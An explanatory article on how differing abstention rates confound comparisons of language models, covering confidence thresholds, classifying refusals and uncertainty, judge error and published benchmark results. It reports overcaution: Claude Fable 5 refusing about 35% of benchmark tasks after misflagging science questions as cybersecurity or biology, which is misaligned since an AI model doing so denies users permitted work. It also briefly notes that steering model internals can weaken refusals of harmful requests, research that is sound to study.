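# Comparing language models that abstain at different rates: instruction following as a confound

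## How unequal abstention misleads a comparison

Researchers usually compare language models by asking each the same questions and scoring the replies. Many tests also let a model decline to answer, including AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its prompt, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model to say when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) grade "24.8" as correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply that the model cannot be certain without checking a table is an abstention, meaning a response that withholds an answer, either by choosing an offered "don't know" option or by saying so in words.

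*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, says a model may abstain because the question is unanswerable or too vague, because it has too little confidence in its answer, or because a reply may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. An abstention is a refusal when the model abstains because it treats the request as one it should not fulfil, not because it is unsure.

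Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 20. Its abstention rate is 20%, and its coverage, the share of all questions to which it gives a scorable answer, is 80%. Its accuracy is 60%, because accuracy counts right answers against all 100 questions. Its conditional accuracy, the share of right answers among the questions it answered, is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Accuracy and conditional accuracy can move in different directions when a model abstains more.

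How often a model abstains depends partly on instruction adherence, meaning how closely it follows the prompt, including instructions about when to abstain and how to format its reply. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with the day and month if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. These answers don't show whether the model had no sense that it didn't know, or had some sense of this but answered anyway despite the words "if you know".

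When two models abstain at different rates, abstention can be a confound, meaning a second difference between the models that could produce the observed gap by itself. Suppose one model makes 30 errors on a test, and another makes 5 but abstains on half the questions. The abstentions might account for the whole gap, so the error counts alone don't show that the second model knows more.

### Confidence first, then a rule

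A model that abstains when uncertain first forms some confidence in its best answer, then follows a rule to answer if that confidence is high enough and abstain if it is not. Two models can differ in their confidence, their rule, or both, and the final reply doesn't show which.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this picture, which comes from research on human and animal decisions, on language models. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 four-option questions with no way to abstain, and recorded the probability it put on the option it chose. Using a separate set of questions, they rescaled these probabilities into calibrated confidence, which means that about 60 of every 100 answers given at 60% are correct. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option for abstaining. Confidence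 in the first round predicted which questions GPT-4o would skip in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times that of question difficulty or any other feature they tried.

Their rule has a simple form:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ)

Here C is the confidence, T is a threshold, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. A model whose confidence equals T is therefore equally likely to answer or abstain. τ sets how abruptly the model switches between the two. If the prompt specifies no confidence level, T is the model's implicit threshold. If the prompt does specify one, such as by telling the model to abstain when it is less than 70% confident, that level is the instructed threshold.

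Correlation alone can't show that confidence drives abstention, so the researchers also changed confidence directly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added or subtracted it while Gemma worked through 500 other questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence, with the prompt and questions unchanged. The shift in confidence accounted for about 67% of the effect and a change in the rule for about 26%, so the two steps are separable but not fully independent. Treating confidence as a single number C is also a simplification, because the confidence that models reported in words helped predict abstention even after accounting for the calibrated probabilities.

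The GPT-4o results show how badly plain accuracy can mislead. With no way to abstain, the model got 63.7% of the questions right. On the same questions with the fifth option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 56.6%. Anyone who saw the two accuracies under different model names would conclude that one model knew twice as much as the other. Conditional accuracy reverses the order, at 69.1% with the fifth option and 63.7% without it.

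### Three models with the same knowledge

In an invented example, three models have identical, calibrated confidence on a test of 100 questions: 90% on 50 of them, 60% on 30 and 30% on 20. If each model answered everything, each would get 45 + 18 + 6 = 69 right. All three receive a prompt to abstain when unsure, with no confidence threshold specified. For simplicity, each model abstains whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, whereas GPT-4o abstains gradually more often as its confidence falls.

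Model A abstains when its confidence is below 40%. It skips the 20 hardest of the 100 questions and answers the other 80, getting 63 right and 17 wrong. Model B abstains below 75%, so it answers only the 50 easiest questions, getting 45 right and 5 wrong. Model C ignores the instruction to abstain and answers all 100.

| | Model A (abstains below 40%) | Model B (abstains below 75%) | Model C (never abstains) |
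|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63 | 45 | 69 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 | 31 |
| Abstained | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Conditional accuracy | 78.75% | 90% | 69% |
| Right minus wrong | 46 | 40 | 38 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 46% | 9% | 100% |

C has the highest raw accuracy, 24 points above B. B makes the fewest errors, fewer than a sixth as many as C, and has the highest conditional accuracy because it answered only the questions it was likely to get right. A ranks first if the score is right answers minus wrong ones. Yet each model gets 45 right on the 50 questions that all three answered, and none of these rankings reflects a difference in knowledge, because the three models in this example know the same amount.

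The bottom row of the table is the most misleading. Jackson and colleagues call this figure the hallucination rate and use it to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it could have given a partial answer or admitted ignorance. C's confidence separates good answers from bad ones exactly as well as B's does, but C scores 100%, the worst possible result, and so looks as if it cannot tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Anyone with access to C's confidence could discard its answers below 75% and get B's results. C fails only at the second step, possibly only because of how it interprets the wording of the prompt.

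Gemma 3 27B is a real example close to C. Kumaran and colleagues told it to abstain when its confidence was below a stated level, using a wording that had worked on GPT-4o. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated level reached 80%. A reworded prompt with the same meaning got it to abstain. If they had used only the first wording, Gemma would have appeared to make almost no use of its own uncertainty.

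Penalizing wrong answers does not settle the ranking, because the best model depends on the size of the penalty. If each right answer earns 1 point, each abstention earns 0, and each wrong answer loses λ points, then A scores 63 − 17λ, B scores 45 − 5λ, and C scores 69 − 31λ. C leads when λ is below 3/7, A leads between 3/7 and 3/2, and B leads above 3/2.

Kalai and colleagues explain this with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. A model that answers with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. So a threshold of 40% suits a penalty of two thirds of a point, and a threshold of 75% suits a penalty of 3 points. C's policy of always answering suits a penalty of zero, which is ordinary right-or-wrong marking. If the prompt does not state the penalty, A, B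 and C each behave as if a different one applied. Kalai and colleagues conclude that when the threshold is unstated, no model will be best in general unless it is always correct.

In practice, scoring tends to favor the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models differ only in that one guesses where the other abstains, the one that guesses scores higher on such a benchmark.

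### Published pairs

Real pairs of models show the same pattern, although we cannot be certain what those models know. The fullest published breakdown is in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues. It compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

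| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Conditional accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

A reader who saw only the accuracies would judge the two models about equal, with o4-mini perhaps slightly ahead. The error rates would suggest that o4-mini is nearly three times as unreliable, and the conditional accuracies would suggest that gpt-5-thinking-mini has almost twice as much knowledge. The bottom row would suggest that o4-mini has almost no ability to recognize its own limits.

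Only the error rate supports a conclusion without further assumptions, and then only about how often each model states something false on this test. The accuracies do not establish which model knows more. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had answered the 52% of questions it skipped, it would have needed to get about 4% of them right to draw level. It might well have done so, but blind guesses can succeed less often than that. OpenAI's own example, guessing a stranger's birthday, succeeds one time in 365. Conditional accuracy errs in favor of gpt-5-thinking-mini, since the questions it skipped were presumably the harder ones for it. The 1% abstention rate of o4-mini does not show whether it can tell what it doesn't know, because a model without that ability would produce the same rate, and so would Model C.

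Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. The rise in accuracy suggests that Astra knows somewhat more, since extra abstentions can only reduce the number of correct answers. The much larger fall in hallucination rate is harder to interpret, because it could come from better awareness of what the model doesn't know, a higher confidence threshold for answering, or closer attention to the sentence in the prompt about not knowing.

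Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a change in the opposite direction. On the public part of the same benchmark, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more answers of both kinds, correct and incorrect. The difference between correct and incorrect answers was slightly lower, within the margin of error. A lower threshold for answering could produce these results with no change in knowledge. Mythos 5.1 would have looked better than Mythos 5 if Anthropic had reported only accuracy, and worse if it had reported only the error count. Anthropic also reported abstentions, so readers can see that a change in how often the model answers may explain both results.

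Rankings across many models have the same weakness. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is a tiny fraction of the size of the leading models, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model can know very little and still have a low hallucination rate, because one that abstained on every question would score zero.

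### When abstaining is the thing to compare

A good objection to removing abstention from a comparison is that models do abstain, and users have to deal with it. A comparison that leaves it out doesn't describe the models as people will use them. OpenAI says in its post that errors are worse than abstentions. Kumaran and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a low-confidence answer usually does more harm than no answer.

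The reply is correct when the question is how a model will behave for its users. A hospital choosing a model to answer questions about drug doses should prefer Model B to Model C, even though the two know the same things. The model's threshold for abstaining, and how readily it follows instructions about that threshold, are part of what the hospital is buying, so in this case abstention is worth studying in its own right.

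Two conditions apply. The test prompt has to resemble the one the hospital will use, since a change of wording can move a model from C's behaviour towards B's. The score also has to weigh errors and unanswered questions in a way that fits the use. Jackson and colleagues subtract wrong answers from right ones, and they acknowledge that a model that abstained on everything would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 they tested. None of the tested models came near doing that, as they all attempted at least 42% of the questions.

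Abstention is a confound when researchers want to know what lies behind a model's answers, such as which facts it has learned, how well it tracks its own limits, or which way its opinions lean. It can mislead even when the test has no right answers. Suppose two models would each lean left on 60 political statements and right on 40 if they replied to all 100. One replies to all of them. The other declines 30 on which it would have leaned left, so its recorded replies are 30 to the left and 40 to the right. A study of political bias would place the two models on opposite sides.

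Evaluators sometimes need to know both what a model can do and what a customer would receive. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway. The evaluators compared Fable 5 with its rivals twice, once on the tasks it had handled alone and once on tasks where Opus 4.8 had supplied some or all of the response. The first comparison bears on what Fable 5 can do, and the second is closer to what a customer would receive.

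Claims about self-knowledge are the hardest to sort because abstention is both the natural evidence for them and the confound. When two of OpenAI's early reasoning models left more SimpleQA questions unattempted than their non-reasoning counterparts, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggested that reasoning might help them recognise what they did not know. Jackson and colleagues attributed Claude 4.1 Opus's top score on their index to stronger calibration. Either explanation may be true. But Models A, B and C have identical calibration by construction, and on that index they would score 46, 40 and 38, with hallucination rates of 46%, 9% and 100%, so a difference in those numbers does not by itself show a difference in self-knowledge. Showing one requires measuring confidence separately from the decision to abstain, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they recorded GPT-4o's confidence before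 it had the option to abstain.

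## Recording and classifying the answers a model does not give

A single count of unanswered questions can combine abstentions with failures to produce a usable answer. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open-weight models hard research questions and had another model label each response, using one label for both abstentions and unusable output. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer and supplied no documents, 31.3% of gpt-oss's responses and 16.4% of Qwen3.5's received that label, which would make gpt-oss appear to abstain about twice as often. When the researchers split the label, they found that gpt-oss had abstained in 29.0% of its responses and Qwen3.5 in only 2.0%. Most of Qwen3.5's missing answers were failures, usually because the model hit its length limit before writing an answer line.

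### Six categories

To avoid this, an evaluator can sort every output into one of six categories: an answer, expressed uncertainty, a refusal, a reframed or two-sided reply, an invalid response (output that nobody can score because it breaks the requested answer format), and empty or filtered output. Some replies fit more than one description, so the order of the checks matters. This order suits most question-and-answer tests:

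1. If there is no text, or the provider blocked it, or it stops at the length limit before reaching an answer, record it as empty or filtered.
2. If a reader can match the reply to exactly one answer, record an answer. Note separately whether the reply broke the format and whether it expressed doubt.
3. If the reply withholds an answer, look at the reason. A lack of knowledge or information makes it expressed uncertainty, and so does choosing a "don't know" option. An appeal to harm, policy or the model's proper role makes it a refusal. A bare "I can't answer that" is an abstention with no stated reason.
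4. If the reply disputes the question, answers a different one, or sets out several positions without choosing, record it as reframed or two-sided.
5. Record anything left over as invalid.

Suppose a prompt asks which drug reverses heparin, a blood thinner. The options are A for vitamin K, B for protamine, C for naloxone, D for flumazenil and E for "I don't know", and the model must reply with one letter. "B" is easy to classify as an answer, and "E" as expressed uncertainty. The following six invented outputs are harder to classify.

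| Output | Category | Note |
|---|---|---|
| "Protamine." | Answer | Matches B but breaks the one-letter format |
| "I'm not certain, but probably B." | Answer | Expresses doubt, so also a partial abstention |
| "I can't give medical advice. Please ask a doctor." | Refusal | The reason is the model's role |
| "Vitamin K and protamine both reverse blood thinners, and doctors choose case by case." | Reframed or two-sided | Discusses two options and picks neither |
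| "Option 3, so D." | Invalid | The third option is C, so the reply contradicts itself |
| No text, with a content-filter flag | Empty or filtered | The provider blocked the output |

Wen and colleagues call replies like the second one, which hedge but still answer, partial abstentions. These replies count toward coverage because they contain an answer that can be scored. They still need their own column in the data, because counting them as abstentions would raise the recorded abstention rate of any model with a cautious tone.

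The fourth output is the most open to dispute. Wen and colleagues treat reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, but they count offering several perspectives without a preference as abstaining. Since researchers disagree about such replies, it is safest to report the abstention rate with and without them.

Blocked outputs are easy to lose, because a script that saves only the text of each reply will store them as blanks. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether rewording a prompt changes the verdicts of models used as judges, identifies them by the provider's flag. Anthropic's flag is "refusal", OpenAI-compatible services use "content_filter", and Google uses "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". The benchmark's code keeps the raw flag with every record.

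### Refusing and not knowing

Two studies from November 2026 suggest that refusals and expressed uncertainty are at least partly different inside the model. If so, separating them matters more than it would if both came from one general tendency to hold back.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, much as Kumaran and colleagues had done with confidence. They used the differences in activity between answerable questions and three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with missing evidence, maths problems with no solution, and questions with false premises. Each difference gives a direction, and they extracted the component that all three share. They also computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests.

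The two directions partly overlap. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.25 in Llama to 0.68 in Gemma. The researchers then added the abstention direction while each model worked on questions it had previously answered. Abstention rose from zero to between 78% and 100%, depending on the model and question set. With a random direction of the same size, it never exceeded 13%. On trivia questions not used to find the abstention direction, abstention reached 88% to 93%.

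Adding the refusal direction produced a different kind of reply from adding the abstention direction. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama replied under the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person, and under the refusal direction that it couldn't provide information on that. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of replies under the abstention direction gave a reason to do with knowledge, while 96% to 100% of those under the refusal direction sounded like safety refusals. The second range is probably too high, because the keyword list used to sort the replies counted bare phrases such as "can't answer" as safety language. Subtracting the abstention direction also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests, so the two behaviors, though distinct, are not independent.

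Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern using pairs of questions that differ in a single phrase. One pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the film. In Qwen3-4B they found one direction for ambiguous questions, another for missing knowledge and a third for conflicts with human values. Steering with one also affected the others, so they share a component. Both studies altered the internals of small models, and neither measures how often one behavior occurs without the other in ordinary use. But they give good reason not to pool the two behaviors in one abstention rate, since a model could often show one and rarely show the other.

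Lim and colleagues' results also show how much partial abstention can matter. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, recorded separately whether each reply expressed an inability to answer and whether it offered an answer anyway. With the abstention direction added, Llama abstained on 98% of questions and Qwen3.5 on 88%, but Llama gave no answer at all in 97% of its replies and Qwen3.5 in only 28%. Nearly all of Qwen3.5's partial abstentions rejected the question's premise and then gave an answer such as "no one".

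### Options, keywords and judges

The simplest way to detect an abstention is to offer it as a numbered option and read off the number, as Kumaran and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This requires no interpretation, but it works only for replies that use the options. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six older models questions from the World Values Survey and requested option numbers in a fixed format. Some replies contained a null value, some gave two different numbers, and some said that an AI has no personal views. The survey has separate codes for people who don't know and people who decline to answer, but the researchers gave null values and refusals the same missing code and left both out of the averages. Those averages therefore don't show whether a model declined a question or only made a formatting error.

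String matching searches each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" or "I can't help". It needs little compute and can be accurate when replies follow a formula. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) audited a keyword detector and found only four false alarms in 4,500 maths and code outputs, although the project has since moved to a different classifier. Replies in ordinary conversation are harder to classify. Lim and colleagues sorted abstentions with 35 safety phrases and 52 knowledge phrases, checking the safety list first. That list includes "I'm sorry", so "I'm sorry, I don't know" counts as a safety refusal. Their sorting still matched human labels on 96% of a sample, but steering had pushed many of those replies firmly towards one type or the other, which may have made them easier to sort.

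Rules about format can also penalize one model more than another. In some of their tests, Pagadala and colleagues let models search for documents, and their scorer accepted an answer only if a line began with "Exact answer:". Nemotron put those words in bold in 23 of its 203 completed runs, and Qwen3.5 did so in 4 of 199. The scorer recorded all of these answers as missing. Removing the bold markers raised Nemotron's correct answers from 21 to 25 in the runs where it already had the decisive passage, but it did not change the direction of any comparison.

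*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing the safety of AI applications, describes two further options. Ready-made refusal classifiers are convenient, but their generic training data may not match the way a particular system refuses. A general language model acting as a judge handles context better but costs more to run. It also needs a definition of refusal, and definitions vary. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which tests whether models behave differently when told they are being evaluated, the judge counts a reply that offers a safe alternative as a refusal. Under the six categories used here, many such replies would count as reframed.

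### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, while others rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, served as the judge and gave a one-word verdict on whether each reply was an abstention.

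The judge's prompt defines abstention broadly. It includes saying "I don't know", correcting a false premise, giving several perspectives, and offering an approximate answer with a disclaimer. It also includes replying "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" to a question with a false premise. This definition suits a benchmark that measures whether a model avoided a misleadingly definite answer. It is less suitable for finding out why two models differ, because it groups together expressed uncertainty, refusals, two-sided replies and some hedged answers. The prompt also includes a label for whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could bias borderline judgements towards the expected answer, so it is better to leave it out when comparing models.

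To test the judge, the researchers labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand. They used half to refine the judge and half to measure its accuracy, and compared it with two larger models. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the number of abstentions each judge would report in a similar sample where people had found 40.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Flagged replies that people confirmed | Abstentions caught | Reported where people found 40 |
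|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | 32 |

The three judges agree with people about equally often, but if 40 of 100 replies were abstentions, the small judge would report about 7 more than the others. Its false alarms and misses nearly cancel, whereas the larger judges' errors are mostly misses. Rates from different judges are therefore not comparable, even with the same prompt. Itai and colleagues, for instance, used the AbstentionBench prompt with gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

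AbstentionBench mainly measures how often a model abstains on questions that call for abstention. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Abstention rates varied widely between datasets, from nearly all questions in a set of unknowable ones to almost none in a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made little difference. The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. Most models rarely abstained when a question had an answer.

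Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained less often, on questions that called for it, than the models they were trained from. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of these questions, against 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 abstained on 43%, against 71% for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop was 24 percentage points, even though both reasoning models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention rate the same or lower. The models often invented the information missing from a question.

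The judge normally read only the final answer. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, and when the judge read both, it also flagged more replies to answerable questions. Evaluators who compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one should classify the same part of each model's output, usually the final answer.

The direction of the drop is more certain than its size. The human check included no reasoning models, so the judge may have missed more of their abstentions. For judge error alone to explain the gap between DeepSeek R1 Distill and Llama 3.3, the judge would have had to catch about 30% fewer of the reasoning model's abstentions, which seems like a lot. The researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which may have made it more likely to answer. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, scored 66%, close to GPT-4o. All of these models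 date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Missing answers that drop out of the results

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) asked six models for single-letter answers to 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and discarded the non-answers. Google's PaLM 2 returned no answer to 26.6% of the questions because its safety filter blocked requests for medical advice. That figure rose to 94.4% when the prompt included one worked example and to 99.5% with two. PMC Llama 13B, a medical model, gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the original questions, and Llama 2 70B gave none to 5.9%. Their missing answers were a mixture of nonsense, multiple answers and refusals. For example, PMC Llama replied "3 OPTION IS CORRECT" to one question.

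Most of the analyses dropped all these non-answers. PaLM 2's published accuracy was 42.9% and Llama 2's was 35.7%. If those figures leave out the non-answers, as the appendix indicates, PaLM 2 answered about 31% of all the questions correctly and Llama 2 about 34%, which reverses their order. Neither ranking establishes which model had more medical knowledge, because a filter determined which questions PaLM 2 could answer. The researchers excluded PaLM 2 from the tests with worked examples, where it had almost no answers left to score.

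About 5% of the exam questions refer to a photograph that the models could not see. GPT-4 sometimes replied to these questions that it needed more information, which the researchers called reasonable, while several other models guessed every time. Yet GPT-4's recorded non-response rate is zero, so the scoring apparently counted these replies as wrong answers.

A model can also decline to confirm a claim, which is different from declining to answer a question. In one condition of Pagadala and colleagues' study, the user claimed to be certain of a wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The study counted "I cannot confirm that" replies as abstentions, even though the model may have been disagreeing with the user. The researchers say this may account for part of the extra abstention under that wording. A separate code for "declines to confirm" would have distinguished these replies from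 refusals to answer.

Another drawback of dropping non-answers, as *JudgeSense* points out, is that each model is scored on a different set of questions. Treating refusal as an answer can be worse. *JudgeSense* measures whether a judge gives the same verdict after a rewording, so if refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### When the classifier errs more on one model

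A classifier with the same error rates for every model makes a real gap look smaller, but it cannot create one. Unequal error rates can. If a model's true abstention rate is a, the classifier will report

measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

where s is the share of abstentions it catches and f is the share of other replies it wrongly flags.

Suppose two models each abstain on 40% of questions. The first always abstains by saying "I don't know", and the classifier catches 95% of its abstentions. The second abstains by writing a paragraph about the limits of the evidence, and the classifier catches 70%. The classifier also wrongly flags 2% of each model's other replies as abstentions. The measured abstention rates are then 39.2% for the first model and 29.2% for the second.

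Labelling a sample of each model's replies by hand will reveal the problem. An evaluator can draw 100 replies from each model that the classifier flagged as abstentions and 100 that it did not, then mix the samples and hide the model's name and the classifier's verdict. Two people label each reply independently and discuss their disagreements. The corrected abstention rate is the flagged share times the proportion of flagged replies that people confirm, plus the unflagged share times the proportion of unflagged replies that people call abstentions. For the second model, the labellers would confirm about 96 of the 100 flagged replies and find about 17 abstentions among the 100 unflagged ones. The corrected rate would then be 0.292 × 0.96 + 0.708 × 0.17, or about 40%, which matches the true rate.

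Published checks are often less thorough than this. Kirichenko and colleagues hand-labelled replies from only 2 of their 20 models. Lim and colleagues took equal samples from each model and hid the model's identity, but they reported one agreement figure for abstention, 89%, across all models. Pagadala and colleagues compared two judges, which agreed on 94.4% of labels, but did not have humans check the labels independently.

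Agreement between two judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because both can make the same mistake. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The kappa between its two judges was between 0.86 and 0.90 in every language. Native speakers then reviewed 320 of the main judge's labels in each of the Indic languages. Their kappa with the judge was at least 0.85 in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, a pattern that reading the disputed replies would quickly have revealed. Disagreements could also be concentrated in one model's style of abstaining, and a kappa pooled across models might hide this.

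Sample size limits how small a gap an evaluator can trust. In the invented example, with 100 labels in each group, the second model's corrected rate is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Detecting a 3-point gap would take many more labels, and most of the extra ones should come from the unflagged replies, since missed abstentions contribute most of the uncertainty.

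## Why the same prompt makes some models abstain more

Even if an evaluator counts abstentions correctly, two models' abstention rates can differ for several reasons. One model may have less knowledge. It may have just as much knowledge but lower confidence in its answers, or a higher confidence threshold for answering. It may respond more strongly to a warning in the prompt, or pick an extra option mainly because the prompt lists one. Its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject. An evaluator would need different evidence to identify each cause.

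| Cause | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| What the model knows | Its accuracy on the same questions with no way to abstain |
| How its confidence is distributed | Its confidence on each question in that run, compared with how often it was right |
| Its implicit threshold | The confidence at which it abstains half the time once it can |
| Its belief in the prompt | Its abstention rate with and without a warning that some questions are faulty |
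| Its reaction to an extra option | Its abstention rate when the extra option is a meaningless word, and its accuracy on the skipped questions when the option is gone |
| Rules its developer trained in | Refusals that follow the subject, language or wording of a request and not its difficulty |

### Four models, one set of questions

Kumaran and colleagues collected the evidence in the first three rows for four models. SimpleQA questions are open-ended, so the researchers had a small Gemma model write three wrong options for each of the 1,000 questions they used. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

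All four models took the test described earlier for GPT-4o, which has no way to abstain in the first phase and adds a fifth option for abstaining in the second. The researchers used each model's confidence from the first phase because adding the fifth option changes the probabilities a model gives to the other four options.

| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 80B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek 671B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
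| Accuracy without the option | 55.1% | 65.8% | 63.7% | 67.7% |
| Abstention rate with the option | 27.2% | 43.8% | 56.6% | 82.0% |
| Implicit threshold | 38% | 67.5% | 77% | 74% |
| Right with the option | 41.6% | 40.1% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
| Wrong with the option | 31.2% | 16.1% | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Coverage | 72.8% | 56.2% | 43.4% | 18.0% |
| Conditional accuracy | 57.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 76.7% |

The last two rows follow from the shares of right and wrong answers. Some figures in the paper's supplement do not match those shares. The supplement gives Gemma a coverage of 68.8% and a conditional accuracy of 60.5%, DeepSeek a coverage of 83.0%, and Qwen a conditional accuracy of 73.1%. Gemma's printed coverage is 100% minus its share of wrong answers, instead of 100% minus its share of abstentions.

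Differences in knowledge do not explain these abstention rates, because the least accurate model would then have abstained most. Gemma was the least accurate and abstained least, while DeepSeek was the most accurate and abstained most. Adding the option to abstain moved DeepSeek from first to last on plain accuracy, and Gemma from last to first.

The models would also have got many of the skipped questions right. DeepSeek answered 677 questions correctly without the option to abstain and 138 with it. If its answers to the questions it still attempted stayed the same, it would have got 539 of the 820 skipped questions right, or 66%. The same calculation gives about 50% for Gemma, 59% for Qwen and 60% for GPT-4o, whereas blind guessing would give 25%. These figures are approximate because models sometimes changed their answers between phases. GPT-4o, for example, kept the same top choice among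 the four real options on 82% of the questions.

The researchers gave the same test to a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The table therefore covers only models that abstained more often, and the full range of abstention rates under this one prompt was 4% to 82%.

### From confidence to a threshold

To find each model's implicit threshold, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to its decisions:

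P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × C + β_D × D)

Here C is the model's first-phase confidence, and D is how easy the question is, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. The three β values are the numbers that best fit the model's decisions. Since σ equals one half when its input is zero, the implicit threshold T is the confidence that makes the expression in brackets zero:

T = −(β₀ + β_D × D) / β_C

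For Gemma, β₀ is 2.692, β_C is −5.575 and β_D is −0.837, and D averages 0.66, so the threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66) / 5.575, or about 0.38. The regression also gives τ = 1/|β_C|, which measures how gradually the model switches from abstaining to answering. Gemma's τ is 0.18, so at 56% confidence, 18 points above its threshold, it still abstains about 27% of the time.

The fitted curves show that the models abstain at different rates even at the same confidence. At 60% confidence, Gemma has a 23% chance of abstaining, Qwen 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek both roughly 70%.

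GPT-4o and DeepSeek therefore follow nearly the same rule, and GPT-4o's published threshold is slightly higher. Yet DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions and GPT-4o on 57%. A model's abstention rate depends on both its threshold and how often its confidence falls below that threshold, and DeepSeek's confidence was usually lower. On DeepSeek's curve, an 82% chance of abstaining corresponds to a confidence of about 46%, far below its threshold. On GPT-4o's curve, a 57% chance corresponds to a confidence of about 72%, only slightly below its threshold.

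DeepSeek's confidence was low even though it was the most accurate of the four models. The low confidence may come largely from the rescaling. DeepSeek's raw probabilities were very overconfident, so the researchers divided its logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, by 29.3, compared with only 4.1 to 5.1 for the other three models. Dividing by 29.3 can turn a raw probability above 99.999999% into one of about 48%.

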